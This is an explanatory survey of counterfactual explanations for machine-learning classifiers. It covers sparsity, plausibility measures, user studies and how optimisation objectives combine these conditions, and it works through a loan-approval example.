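
A smaller total change to the pixels may not be easier to understand. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) consider a face that a classifier places almost on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious". A faint adjustment of unrelated pixels could change the classification. The researchers would rather change the mouth clearly and leave everything else alone, and they conclude that sparsity in "some meaningful semantic space" matters more than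 making the smallest possible change.

Bender and colleagues' own method still works partly with pixels. It penalises the L1 distance between the two images and also resets some regions of the counterfactual to the original pixels, which makes the region a unit of change. An earlier method, ACE, resets regions only once, after the search has finished. Bender and colleagues reset them at every step, because a single reset at the end can make the image sparser but worsen its other desirable properties.

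Counting attributes is closer to what a viewer notices. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) introduced DiVE, a method that searches the latent space of a generative model, where each point is a compressed code from which the model can rebuild an image. A separate network recognised attributes in the faces before and after the change. For a classifier of whether a person looks young, the main version of DiVE changed 4.81 attributes on average, compared with 6.92 for an older method, xGEM+.

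Another method in the comparison, PE, changed only 3.74 attributes, but about 95 per cent of its explanations were trivial: they altered little except the attribute the classifier was supposed to detect. An explanation that a person would look less young if she looked older does not help a developer find a bias. The main version of DiVE gave non-trivial explanations in about 44 per cent of cases. Attribute counts also depend on how finely the attributes divide the face. A smile counts as two changes if the list of attributes separates the mouth from the cheeks, but as one if the list is coarser.

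For text, Van Looveren and colleagues suggest counting the changed tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inserting "not" then counts as a very small change even though it reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a harmless paraphrase may count as ten changes. A rare word can consist of several tokens, so replacing it counts for more than replacing a common one.

Counting changes is also difficult in sequences, because the count depends on how the steps are aligned. Buliga and colleagues give the example of a flat rental with eight steps: application, automatic check, manual check, phone call, acceptance, offer, phone call and booking an appointment. If the last step is changed to sending documents, their measure counts one change. Deleting the manual check instead moves every later step up one place, so a comparison by position finds differences in six of the eight places. A measure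 that allowed for insertions and deletions would count one change.

### Whether people prefer few changes

Many researchers have assumed, without testing it, that people want few changes. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) observe that most researchers never commit to a best number of changes, and that the user studies which showed a general benefit of counterfactuals used explanations with only one change. Such studies cannot show whether one change is better than three.

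Keane and colleagues report one series of studies that varied the number of differences. Participants rated explanations with two or three differences much higher than those with one. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites work in which people judged explanations of varying sparsity for concreteness, relevance and coherence, and appeared to prefer three or four differences. The two summaries may describe the same experiments, so they may not be independent evidence. Both also rely on ratings, and a more detailed explanation could seem better without being easier to use.

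Warren and colleagues measured understanding directly, but they varied the kind of change and kept the number of changes at one. They recruited 127 people online to predict whether an app would judge a drinker to be over the legal limit for driving. The app used units of alcohol, body weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the stomach was full. Each participant made 40 predictions with feedback and then 40 without it. With the feedback, one group saw counterfactuals, another saw causal statements such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and a control group saw only the outcome.

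The counterfactual group was right 63.6 per cent of the time and the control group 59.0 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference. The causal group, at 61.4 per cent, did not differ significantly from either. All groups were more accurate about the two categorical features, gender and stomach fullness, than about the three numerical ones, and improved between the two phases only on the categorical ones. The improvement did not depend on the type of explanation, so it seems to have come from practice. The number of values a feature has may matter more than its type, since duration had 60 values in the test materials and gender had two.

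Greta Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), reports experiments with 136 and 211 people in which explanations about categorical features were again easier to understand. In two others, with 213 and 313 people, participants generally preferred simple explanations, but the preference depended on factors such as how probable the explanation was. These results support favouring simple explanations in many situations, but not a rule that changing one feature is always best.

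Choudhury and colleagues ran a pilot study on which changes people would rather make. Twenty online workers each looked at 20 refused loan applications and chose between two counterfactuals for each. They chose the sparser option in about 69 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice. But the researchers had picked the pairs so that one option had a smaller range-scaled L1 distance and the other had a smaller distance when each feature was weighted by how hard it is to change. They had not controlled the number of changes, so the 69 per cent may partly reflect other differences between the options.

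The fixed weights did badly, winning only about 36 per cent of the choices, and the participants' comments suggested why. One person would rather change employer than ask for a smaller loan, while others ranked the amount of the loan as the easiest thing to change. The researchers then interviewed 41 people twice. They used 25 choices from the first interview to estimate weights w_i for each person, and measured the distance as

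Σ w_i · |x'_i − x_i| / range_i

In the second interview, each person chose between the options in 15 new pairs, where one option had the smaller unweighted distance and the other had the smaller personally weighted distance. They chose the personally weighted option 80.2 per cent of the time. Most participants probably came from the circles around one American university, and they were only imagining a refusal. Still, their strong preference for the personally weighted option suggests that which features change matters to people at least as much as how many.

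Many participants also had limits beyond which they rejected a change. One said they could not realistically raise their income by more than 20 per cent without changing jobs. Such limits act like the cap on savings in the loan example. If the applicant finds saving twice as hard as earning, her weighted distance is 2.5 for (0, 1.25) and 1.67 for (1.67, 0), so she should prefer the rise in income. If she also cannot raise her income by more than 1, she can make neither single-feature change, and the remaining option with the smallest weighted distance is (1, 0.5), which changes two features.

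## The in-distribution condition: requiring the input to look real

The one-feature change (0, 1.25) gets the loan applicant approved, but it puts her outside the band of real applicants. The training data therefore contained no evidence about people like that, and she may have no realistic way of becoming one. The in-distribution condition is meant to exclude such counterfactuals.

Checking one feature at a time would not exclude it, because savings of 1.25 and her present income are each ordinary and only the combination is unusual. Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, point out that several well-known methods, including DiCE, handle plausibility only through permitted ranges for single features. Such ranges cannot express a relation between two features.

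### The condition and its threshold

If the density p is known, the condition is p(x') ≥ τ. A stricter, class-conditional form is p(x' | y_T) ≥ τ, where the density covers only cases that actually belong to the target class. For the bank, those might be the borrowers who repaid. Suppose many past borrowers had figures near (0.6, 0.8), but nine in ten of them defaulted, and most borrowers who repaid had much higher figures. An applicant at (0.6, 0.8) would then resemble past borrowers in general but not those who typically repaid, so she could pass the first test and fail the second.

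Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, define x' as plausible if it is a draw from the true class-conditional distribution of the target class. Nobody can check this for a single input, since any input with a density above zero could have been drawn, so a usable test needs a density threshold. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, set a threshold on the joint density p(x', y_T), which is the class-conditional density multiplied by the target class's share of the data. If one case in five belongs to the target class, a joint threshold of 0.02 is the same as a class-conditional threshold of 0.1.

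The true density is unknown because a bank has only a finite list of records. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 combinations, so a bank with 50,000 customers has no record of most of them. Some of the missing combinations are impossible and others haven't appeared yet, but the bank cannot tell which are which from the records alone.

Even when the density is known, someone must still choose the threshold τ. If the bank records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, every density becomes 1,000 times larger, so no single value of τ suits all data. Artelt and Hammer set τ at the median density of the training cases in the target class. This is strict, because about half of the real cases in the class would fail it. For one feature with a bell-shaped distribution, only values within about 0.67 standard deviations of the mean would pass.

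### Stand-ins for the density

Nobody has the true density, so every method uses a substitute. To compare some of them, suppose the bank has nine past applicants, at (0, 0), (0.25, 0.25) and so on up to (2, 2). The model would approve all three candidates below. The first is close to the past applicants, the second is the one-feature change, and the third keeps income and savings in proportion but is far richer than any past applicant.

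| Candidate | Distance to nearest record | Local Outlier Factor | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| (0, 1.25) | 0.90 | 2.55 | 0.88 |
| (10, 10) | 11.31 | 21.7 | 0 |

#### Distance to training points

The simplest substitute is the distance from x' to the nearest training case in the target class, min dist(x', x_i). It accepts anything close to a record, including a record that is itself an outlier or a typing error. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore use the average distance to a sample of n target-class cases:

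(1/n) Σ dist(x', x_i)

One bad record hardly affects the average distance to the target cases, but that average tends to be lowest in the middle of the data, even when no cases lie there. If the target cases form a ring of radius 1, the centre is at a distance of 1 from all of them, while a point on the ring is at an average distance of about 1.27, so the empty centre gets a better score than any real case.

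#### Local Outlier Factor

The Local Outlier Factor (LOF) compares how isolated a candidate is with how isolated its neighbours are. It starts from the candidate's k nearest records. The reachability distance to a neighbour is the ordinary distance, or the neighbour's distance to its own k-th nearest record if that is larger. Write R(x') for the average reachability distance from the candidate to its neighbours, and R(o) for the same average computed for a neighbour o. Then

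LOF(x') = R(x') × average of 1/R(o) over the k neighbours

A score near 1 means the candidate is about as close to other records as its neighbours are, and a much higher score marks an outlier.

With k = 2, the two records nearest to (0, 1.25) are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.75), both 0.90 away. Each of those records has neighbours 0.354 away on either side, so R(o) is 0.354 and the LOF is 0.90/0.354, or about 2.55. For (0.6, 0.8), the same two records are nearest, 0.32 and 0.16 away. Both distances are below 0.354, so the rule replaces them with 0.354 and the LOF is exactly 1.

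LOF is a ratio, so it does not change if every distance becomes ten times larger. A candidate among a few very rich, widely spaced customers can therefore score about 1 even though it is far from all of them and the density there is tiny. A small cluster of false records also passes if it contains more than k records.

*CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) uses LOF in a reward for a program that generates counterfactuals. The formula, exp(min(0, LOF + 1)), makes sense only if the sign of LOF is reversed, so that ordinary cases score about −1. On that scale, (0.6, 0.8) gets the full reward of 1 and (0, 1.25) gets about 0.21, so the program is less likely to generate (0, 1.25) but still can. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) instead discards every candidate on the wrong side of a LOF threshold by giving it an infinite penalty.

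#### Density models

Another approach is to estimate p from the records. A kernel density estimate puts a small bump on each training case and adds the bumps up, p̂(x) = Σ α_i k(x, x_i), where k is the shape of the bump and α_i its weight. The width of the bumps matters a great deal, because very narrow bumps rule out nearly everything except copies of the records, while very wide ones give high density to gaps where no real case belongs.

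A Gaussian mixture instead uses a few large bell-shaped components, p̂(x) = Σ π_j N(x | μ_j, Σ_j), each with a weight π_j, a centre μ_j and a spread Σ_j. It can go wrong when the number or shape of the components doesn't suit the data. For example, a single component fitted to two separate clusters peaks in the gap between them.

Artelt and Hammer wanted a condition that standard optimisers could handle quickly. They replaced the sum in the mixture with its largest term, which is never greater than the sum. A candidate that passes the simplified test therefore also passes the test on the full mixture, although some that the mixture would accept now fail. For each component, the condition becomes

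(x' − μ_j)ᵀ Σ_j⁻¹ (x' − μ_j) + c_j ≤ −2 log δ

where δ is the density threshold and c_j is a constant. The inputs that satisfy this fill an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. The program looks for the nearest valid input inside each ellipse and returns the closest one overall. In their example this raised the computing time from 30 to 70 milliseconds per case.

They tested it on five data sets with two kinds of classifier, and the density condition always moved the counterfactuals farther from the original. On wine data with softmax regression, a linear classifier, the median L1 distance rose from 5.19 to 49.59. Some of these increases bought a lot of realism and others very little. On the iris data, the same classifier's median log-density rose from −34.55 to −0.75 while the distance rose from 1.80 to 4.06. For a decision tree on house prices, the distance rose from 0.01 to 14.92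 and the log-density only from −40.49 to −37.84. (A separate kernel estimate supplied the densities in this comparison, so the method was not marking its own work.)

An input can have high density without looking real, especially when there are many features. Suppose there are 100 independent features, each with a standard normal distribution. The density is highest for a person who is exactly average on all of them, about e⁵⁰ times higher than for a typical person. But typical people are at a distance of about 10 from that average, and practically nobody is within 5. The exactly average person therefore meets a minimum density requirement despite resembling no real person.

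A related failure occurs in deep generative models, which can give a higher likelihood to unfamiliar kinds of images than to images like their training data. Adding an upper limit on the density would exclude the perfectly average person, but an odd input can also have a density in the normal range. Density also depends on how the features are represented. If an income of $10,000 has five times the density of an income of $100,000, switching to the logarithm of income gives the higher income twice the density of the lower. Whether a person passes a density threshold can therefore depend on the scale chosen for the data.

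#### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. If it was trained on real data, it should rebuild realistic inputs well and unrealistic ones badly. The reconstruction error ‖x' − A(x')‖, where A(x') is the rebuilt version of x', can therefore measure how implausible x' is.

For the nine records, a one-number code is enough. The autoencoder averages income and savings and outputs that average for both. This turns (0, 1.25) into (0.625, 0.625), an error of 0.88, and (0.6, 0.8) into (0.7, 0.7), an error of 0.14. Limiting the error to 0.354 would reproduce the band |x1 − x2| ≤ 0.5. But the autoencoder also copies (10, 10) with no error. It has learned that income and savings go together but not how large they get, so it accepts applicants far beyond the data.

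Artelt and Hammer have further objections to an earlier method that adds the reconstruction error to the search objective. A weighted sum doesn't guarantee that the result is plausible or even valid, and someone has to tune the weights. A good autoencoder is also hard to build from little data.

#### Searching among codes

A generative model can go further by limiting what the search can propose. REVISE, which Altmeyer and colleagues compare with their own method, uses a variational autoencoder and, like DiVE, searches among codes. A function G turns each code z into a candidate input x' = G(z), so the search can return only inputs that G can produce.

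With the simple code above, G(z) = (z, z), and the nearest approval is at z = 5/7, or (0.71, 0.71). The search can't return (0.6, 0.8), although that input is realistic and closer, because G has no code for it. If an applicant's own data don't fit the pattern, encoding also changes them before the search begins. Someone at (0, 0.4) becomes (0.2, 0.2), so part of the difference between her and her counterfactual comes from the generative model. G may also produce unrealistic inputs from codes unlike those in training.

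#### Discriminators

A discriminator is a classifier trained to tell real cases from generated ones. If it were perfect, and saw equal numbers of each, its output would be

D(x') = p(x') / (p(x') + g(x'))

where g is the density of the generated cases. A high value means that x' is much more common among real cases than among generated ones, which is different from being common. With p at 0.001 and g at 0.0001, D is about 0.91, and it would still be 0.91 if both densities were a million times smaller. A discriminator is also unreliable where it has seen neither real nor generated cases. It is most useful during the training of a generative adversarial network, where the generator and the discriminator improve together.

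#### Explicit rules

Bobek and colleagues' method, DANCE, adds rules about how features vary together. The rules are conditional probabilities, such as a probability of zero that a man is pregnant, and linear relations between features. DANCE can learn them from data or take them from an expert, and it penalises a counterfactual that breaks them. In the loan example, a rule that savings should follow income would count against (0, 1.25). An expert can read and correct such a rule, which is much harder with a density model, but the rules exclude only the implausible combinations that an expert has thought of or the program has found. Bobek and colleagues treat the rules as constraints on plausibility and do not claim that they describe causes.

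### Comparing whole sets of counterfactuals

Researchers who evaluate a method sometimes compare all of its counterfactuals with real data at once. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) use in *Counterfactual Training*. It needs a kernel k(a, b), a similarity score that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is then

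average k within the counterfactuals + average k within the real cases − 2 × average k between the two sets

If both sets follow the same distribution, the three terms cancel and the expected result is 0.

A low MMD across a set of counterfactuals does not guarantee that each one is realistic. Suppose a fraction ε of them is absurd and the rest follow the real distribution exactly. The squared MMD is then ε² times its value if all of them were absurd, which is at most 2 with this kernel. If one applicant in a hundred receives an absurd counterfactual, the squared MMD is therefore at most 0.0002, which is too small to notice.

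The measure can also give a poor score when each counterfactual looks real on its own. If a method gave every applicant the same ordinary record, that record would be realistic, but the set would have none of the variety of the real data. Minimal counterfactuals gather near the decision boundary, so we should expect some discrepancy between them and the real data.

### Connection to correctly classified cases

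A density condition depends only on the data, not on how the model came to give its prediction at x'. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) proposed a condition that involves both the data and the model. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training case that the model classifies correctly, and the model gives the target prediction everywhere along the path. If no such path exists, the counterfactual is in an isolated region of the target class that contains no correctly classified training case.

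They show such a pocket in a forest of three decision trees trained on two interlocking half-moons of data. The forest was 98 per cent accurate on test cases, but near one blue case it labelled a small square region red even though the region contained no red training cases. A search for the nearest counterfactual could easily return a point in that square, and the explanation would then rest on an accident of how the trees divided the space.

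A program that can only query the model cannot check every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues replace the path with a chain of points, each less than ε from the next and all with the target prediction. Their test draws many points around x, out to the nearest correctly classified case of another class, and groups those that chains can link. It then samples farther out to check whether the remaining groups connect to any other training case. A chain can jump over a narrow strip of the wrong class if ε is too large, and the test can miss small pockets if it draws too few samples. Laugel and colleagues found a high risk of unjustified counterfactuals on several data sets, and report that most existing methods did not distinguish them from justified ones.

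A justified counterfactual can still be implausible. In the loan example, all approvals lie on one side of a straight line, so a straight path connects any approved input to any correctly approved record. The one-feature change (0, 1.25) is therefore justified, but so is the implausible (0, 1000). A pocket is not justified, but it may lie where real applicants are common, and then an ordinary density test accepts it. The class-conditional test should reject it if no one there belongs to the target class.

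### Faithfulness to what the model has learned

Altmeyer and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection to plausibility. They trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits and used three methods to generate counterfactuals that turn a particular 9 into a 7. The method of Wachter and colleagues returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A second method returned something that looked like an adversarial example, and REVISE returned a much more plausible 7. The network gave all three a very high probability of being a 7.

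All three are valid, so validity can't settle which of them best describes the network. The REVISE image looks best, but part of the credit belongs to the separate generative model, which knows what a 7 looks like whether or not the classifier does. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore distinguish two conditions:

- plausible: x' could come from p(x | y_T), the true distribution of the target class
- faithful: x' could come from p_θ(x | y_T), the distribution implied by the model, where θ stands for the model's parameters

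To obtain the second distribution, they treat a classifier's score for the target class as a measure of how well an input fits that class. The energy of an input is the negative of this score, so low energy means a good fit. Starting from random inputs, they repeatedly step towards lower energy and add noise, which produces samples of the class as the classifier has learned it. The unfaithfulness of x' is its average distance from these samples, the same formula as for implausibility but with generated cases in place of real ones.

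The search method ECCCo adds the energy of x' to the usual terms for the target prediction and the distance from x. It also adds a penalty based on conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-out data to work out which labels are reasonable for an input. The penalty increases if several labels are reasonable for x', which pushes the search away from ambiguous inputs. ECCCo uses no separate generative model, so its counterfactuals are only as plausible as the classifier allows. It needs the classifier's gradients, so it doesn't work on black-box classifiers.

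A classifier may contain little information about which inputs are plausible, as the loan model shows. Its score is 0 at both (0, 1.25) and (0.6, 0.8), so the two points have the same energy. The formula 3x1 + 4x2 − 5 does not encode the band where real applicants lie in the data, so a search guided only by this model has no basis for favoring the realistic candidate.

### How realism can hide a fault

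Suppose an error in the bank's training data has made the model also approve anyone whose savings exceed their income by more than 0.8, on the scales of the loan example. The nearest approval for the applicant at (0, 0) is then just beyond (−0.4, 0.4), where she earns less than she does now. A developer who saw this would know that something was wrong. But the point is outside the band of realistic inputs, so a search limited to that band would return (0.6, 0.8), the same point it would return for a model without the error.

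Artelt and Hammer prove that if a classifier makes no errors on data from the true distribution, any input with enough density in the target class already gets the target prediction. The requirement M(x') = y_T is therefore redundant, and the nearest plausible counterfactual is the same for every such classifier, even if they treat unrealistic inputs differently. Perfect classifiers are rare, but a second theorem only requires the classifier to be right about the original input and the nearest sufficiently dense input in each other class.

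In experiments, the density condition seems to make the counterfactuals of different models more alike. On images of digits, softmax regression and a decision tree had different counterfactuals without the condition and nearly identical ones with it. On the iris data, the median distances were 1.80 and 1.19 without the condition and 4.06 for both with it. A developer can learn very little about either of two different models from an explanation that is the same for both.

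A loan applicant needs a counterfactual that describes someone she could resemble, and a fault in the model that affects no real applicant is of little interest to her. A developer or an auditor needs to see that fault, because someone could exploit it with a false application, or it could affect future customers who differ from past ones. An unrealistic counterfactual that reveals the fault is more useful to the developer than a realistic one that doesn't.

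### Changing the model instead of the search

If a faithful counterfactual looks unrealistic, one can also try to improve the model. Counterfactual training, a method from Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, generates counterfactuals while the network is still learning. It then adjusts the network so that real cases in the target class score higher for that class and the generated counterfactuals score lower. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two adjustments increasingly cancel out. The method also treats unfinished counterfactuals, which differ only slightly from the original input, as adversarial examples and trains the network to resist them.

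Altmeyer and colleagues compared counterfactual training with ordinary training on nine data sets, four of them synthetic. They used ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals, so that any gain in realism would come from the classifier. The table gives the percentage reduction in implausibility, first by average distance to the target class and then by MMD. A negative figure means the counterfactuals became less plausible, and "n.s." marks a change not significant at the 1 per cent level. The last column gives the validity rate under ordinary training, then under counterfactual training.

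| Data set | Reduction, average distance | Reduction, MMD | Validity, ordinary → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | 26.3 | 51.3 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Concentric circles | 58.9 | 93.8 | 0.51 → 1.00 |
| Interlocking moons | 19.6 | 8.0 (n.s.) | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Overlapping clusters | −1.9 (n.s.) | −27.7 (n.s.) | 0.98 → 0.86 |
| Adult census | 0.2 (n.s.) | 34.4 | 0.99 → 0.68 |
| California housing | 10.7 | 63.1 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
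| Credit-card default | 10.1 | 50.4 | 1.00 → 0.72 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7 | 24.8 | 1.00 → 0.94 |
| MNIST digits | 6.4 | −70.3 (n.s.) | 1.00 → 1.00 |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 90 per cent comes from the concentric circles. On the real data, average distance fell by about 10 per cent at best. The overlapping clusters showed no improvement on either measure, and the census data showed no improvement in average distance. The paper attributes the census result to the many categorical features, which made valid counterfactuals hard to generate during training. The MMD result for MNIST has a standard error of about 218 percentage points, which is too large to tell whether MMD improved or worsened.

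The plausibility figures cover only valid counterfactuals. After counterfactual training, around three in ten attempts on the census and credit-card data failed to reach the target, compared with almost none before. The improvement in plausibility on those data sets may therefore come partly from excluding the difficult cases. The authors reply that a longer search would find more valid counterfactuals, and that the method is meant to remove unrealistic ones that require little change to the input. That is reasonable, but an applicant whose search fails gets no explanation.

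The researchers also ran tests in which certain features, such as age, could not change. Counterfactual training made valid counterfactuals 66 per cent closer to the original on Give Me Some Credit and 44 per cent closer on the housing data. They were 18 per cent farther away on the credit-card data and 35 per cent farther on MNIST, probably because realism required larger changes. Ordinary accuracy held up on most data sets but fell substantially on Give Me Some Credit.

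### Whether plausible counterfactuals help people learn

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested whether people learn more from plausible counterfactuals than from the closest ones. Participants ran a zoo for aliens in a game and had to discover which combination of five plants made the pack grow. After every second round, the game showed them a choice that would have given a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual, and the other saw a "plausible" one, which in this study had to be a case from the training data.

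The researchers recruited 100 people online and, after quality checks, analysed data from 74 of them, 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. They expected the plausible group to do better, but the closest group had significantly larger packs in the last two of the 12 rounds. The difference over the whole game was not significant. The groups did not differ in how quickly they decided or in how useful they found the explanations.

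The closest group also showed no better understanding of the rule. When asked which of the five plants were relevant, participants in the plausible group classified an average of 3.2 correctly, compared with 2.9 in the closest group. The difference was not significant, but only the plausible group did better than chance here. The closest counterfactuals may have helped people improve their last choice without teaching them much about why it worked.

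Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a small change is easier to understand, and that people may find a close alternative more plausible. They also note that nobody already knows what aliens eat, so no combination could seem unrealistic to a newcomer.

The result is even less relevant to the density condition because of how the data were built. The full data set contained every combination of plants equally often, so the true density was the same everywhere. The model was trained on a sample of this set, and a combination missing from the sample was as realistic as one in it. The closest counterfactuals were therefore as in-distribution as the "plausible" ones, and the experiment measured how much less helpful explanations were when restricted to recorded cases. In lending, some combinations of attributes are rare and applicants often know which, so realism could help them in a way it could not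 help the zookeepers.

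## Joining the three conditions in one problem

A program that searches for a counterfactual has to handle validity, sparsity and realism together, and they can conflict. In the loan example, the one-feature change (0, 1.25) wins approval but lies outside the band of real applicants. If the applicant stays inside the band and changes only one feature, she can raise it by at most 0.5, which brings her score to −3 at best. Researchers deal with such conflicts by making some conditions compulsory, adding up penalties, multiplying scores, or returning a range of compromises for the user to choose from.

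### Hard constraints

The one-line definition of a counterfactual explanation makes validity and plausibility hard constraints. Any solution is therefore valid, and it is plausible as long as the estimate of the density p is right.

In the loan example, at least two features have to change to satisfy both constraints. The inputs (0.6, 0.8), (1, 1) and (5, 5) are all approved, lie inside the band and have an L0 distance of 2, so a program needs a second criterion to choose among them. If it uses the L2 distance, it returns (0.6, 0.8), which is the closest approved input even without the band constraint.

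The L1 distance gives a different answer. An applicant who raises her income by t needs extra savings of (5 − 3t)/4 to reach the boundary, so her total change is 1.25 + 0.25t. This is smallest when t is as small as the band allows. That value is t = 3/7, where her savings exceed her income by exactly 0.5. The counterfactual is therefore (3/7, 13/14), or about (0.43, 0.93), with a total change of 1.357. Without the band, the best answer was (0, 1.25), which changes only savings and has a total change of 1.25. Keeping the counterfactual realistic adds about 9 per cent to the total change and requires the applicant to change her income as well.

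Hard constraints can also contradict each other. If the bank adds a rule that a counterfactual may change only one feature, no input satisfies every constraint, and someone has to decide which one to relax. When a search that samples candidates finds nothing, it is hard to tell whether no counterfactual exists or the search missed it. Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*, prove that checking whether a counterfactual exists is NP-complete in their framework, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

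Verma and colleagues describe methods that solve the problem with linear programming, mixed-integer programming or SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. These methods give guarantees, but they work only for classifiers with a linear or piecewise linear structure.

### Wachter's objective and the weight λ

Wachter and colleagues moved the target prediction into the objective itself:

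arg min over x', max over λ, of λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

Here f(x') is the model's numerical prediction, y' is the target, d is the distance, and λ is the weight on the squared prediction error. If the prediction misses the target at all, the expression grows without limit as λ increases, so only inputs that hit the target exactly have a finite maximum over λ. The formula picks the closest of these inputs. Read literally, it is equivalent to the hard-constrained problem, and it has no finite solution if no input receives the target prediction.

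In practice, they solve for x' with one value of λ, then raise λ and solve again until the prediction is close enough to the target. This search can settle on an input that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. They suggest offering the other results to the user as alternative explanations.

Later papers write the objective differently. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, attribute this version to Wachter and colleagues:

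(f(x') − s)² + λ d(x, x')

where s is the target score. The two versions have the same solutions if one weight is the reciprocal of the other, so a weight of 10 on the error corresponds to 0.1 on the distance. But a larger λ now pulls the answer back towards x. Pawelczyk and colleagues still describe λ as increasing until the score reaches its target, which suits the original formula and is the wrong way round for theirs. A programmer who followed both the formula and the instruction would move steadily away from a valid counterfactual.

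Neither version contains a term for realism, so the search can return impossible values, as it did in the law-school experiment. Wachter and colleagues looked for the smallest changes that would give each student an average predicted grade, measuring distance by the unweighted sum of squared changes. The search assigned students a race of 0.3, 0.9 or −0.4, although the data contained only 0 and 1. The researchers then fixed race at 0 and at 1 in separate runs and kept the closer result, which amounts to adding a hard constraint. Race now took valid values, but the counterfactual for one student with a grade-point average of 3.7 had an average of −1.6. When they scaled each feature by its spread, the figure became 3.5. The better distance removed the impossible value in this case, but the objective still allowed such values.

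### Why a fixed penalty misses the target

Raising λ step by step is necessary because a squared-error penalty with a fixed weight falls short of the target. For a linear score, we can work out by how much. Write δ = x' − x for the change, w for the list of the model's coefficients and m for the missing score, s − f(x). With squared L2 distance, the problem in the later notation is to minimise

(w·δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖²

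For a given length, a change raises the score most if it points in the direction of w, so the solution has the form δ = a·w for some number a. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = m/(λ + ‖w‖²), so

δ = m·w/(λ + ‖w‖²)

The score then falls short of its target by mλ/(λ + ‖w‖²), which is above zero for every positive λ. In the loan example, w = (3, 4), ‖w‖² = 25 and s = 0, so m = 5.

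| λ on the distance | Equivalent λ on the error | Counterfactual | Score f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | (0.3, 0.4) | −2.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | (0.5, 0.67) | −0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | (0.58, 0.77) | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 10 | (0.598, 0.797) | −0.02 |

All four answers are refusals. The penalty is the square of the error, so near the target, halving the error barely reduces the penalty, while each further step still adds to the distance. The search stops where these two effects balance, always on the refusal side of the boundary.

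Pawelczyk and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for δ, but they also give a weight that they say reaches the target exactly, λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1). In the loan example this weight is 25/24, or about 1.04, and the resulting score is −0.2, which misses the target. The mistake comes from an extra factor of λ in their appendix that does not follow from their formula. No positive weight reaches the target, and the answer only approaches (0.6, 0.8) as λ shrinks towards zero.

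One remedy is to set the target score past the boundary. With λ = 25 and a target score of 5 instead of 0, m becomes 10 and the solution is exactly (0.6, 0.8), with a score of 0. This works only if the penalty's shortfall is known in advance, which it usually is not for a real model.

Another remedy is to penalise the absolute error instead of its square. Guerrero and Rojas do this in ACE, which minimises d(x, x') + λ|f(x') − 0.5|, where f is now an estimated probability and 0.5 is the boundary. For the loan score, with its boundary at 0, and the L2 distance, the objective becomes ‖δ‖ + λ|f|. Moving one unit in the best direction adds 1 to the distance term and removes 5 points of error, which lowers the penalty by 5λ. If λ is above 1/5, the minimum is therefore at the boundary. If λ is below 1/5, any step increases the objective, so the program returns the original application unchanged.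 A finite weight is enough, but it has to be found, and ACE does this by raising λ in stages.

ACE imposes its conditions in different ways. It gives sparsity a fixed weight and makes plausibility a hard constraint through an infinite penalty for outliers. For validity, ACE may receive only approvals and refusals from the model, so it fits a second, probabilistic model to those outputs and searches that instead. A point on the estimated boundary can still be rejected by the real model, so a final query is needed to confirm it.

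### Adding up penalties

Verma and colleagues extend the original objective to cover the remaining conditions:

λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x') + g(x' − x) + l(x'; X)

The term g penalises a lack of sparsity, and l penalises distance from the training data X. Only the prediction error has a weight that grows, so validity eventually takes priority. Distance, sparsity and realism have fixed weights relative to each other, so a large enough improvement in one can outweigh a failure in another.

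A sum of finite penalties can rank any set of candidates, even one that contains no counterfactual. A program that minimises this sum therefore returns a candidate even when a solver with hard constraints would report that no solution exists. A near miss can be informative, but the person who receives it cannot tell from its form whether it is a counterfactual. Someone has to run the model on x' and separately check whether x' is realistic.

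If validity is a yes-or-no score, a weighted sum can still put it first. Isa and colleagues maximise

0.50 × valid + 0.30 × proximity + 0.20 × (1 − changed features/n)

where "valid" is 1 or 0, n is the number of features, and proximity runs from 0 to 1. An invalid candidate can score at most 0.50, since it gets nothing from the first term, while a valid one scores at least 0.50. The sum therefore never ranks a refusal above an approval. With a weight of 0.40 on validity and 0.60 shared between the others, the unchanged application would score 0.60 and could beat a valid counterfactual that required large changes. The cost of a yes-or-no score is that it gives the search no indication of whether a failed candidate was close.

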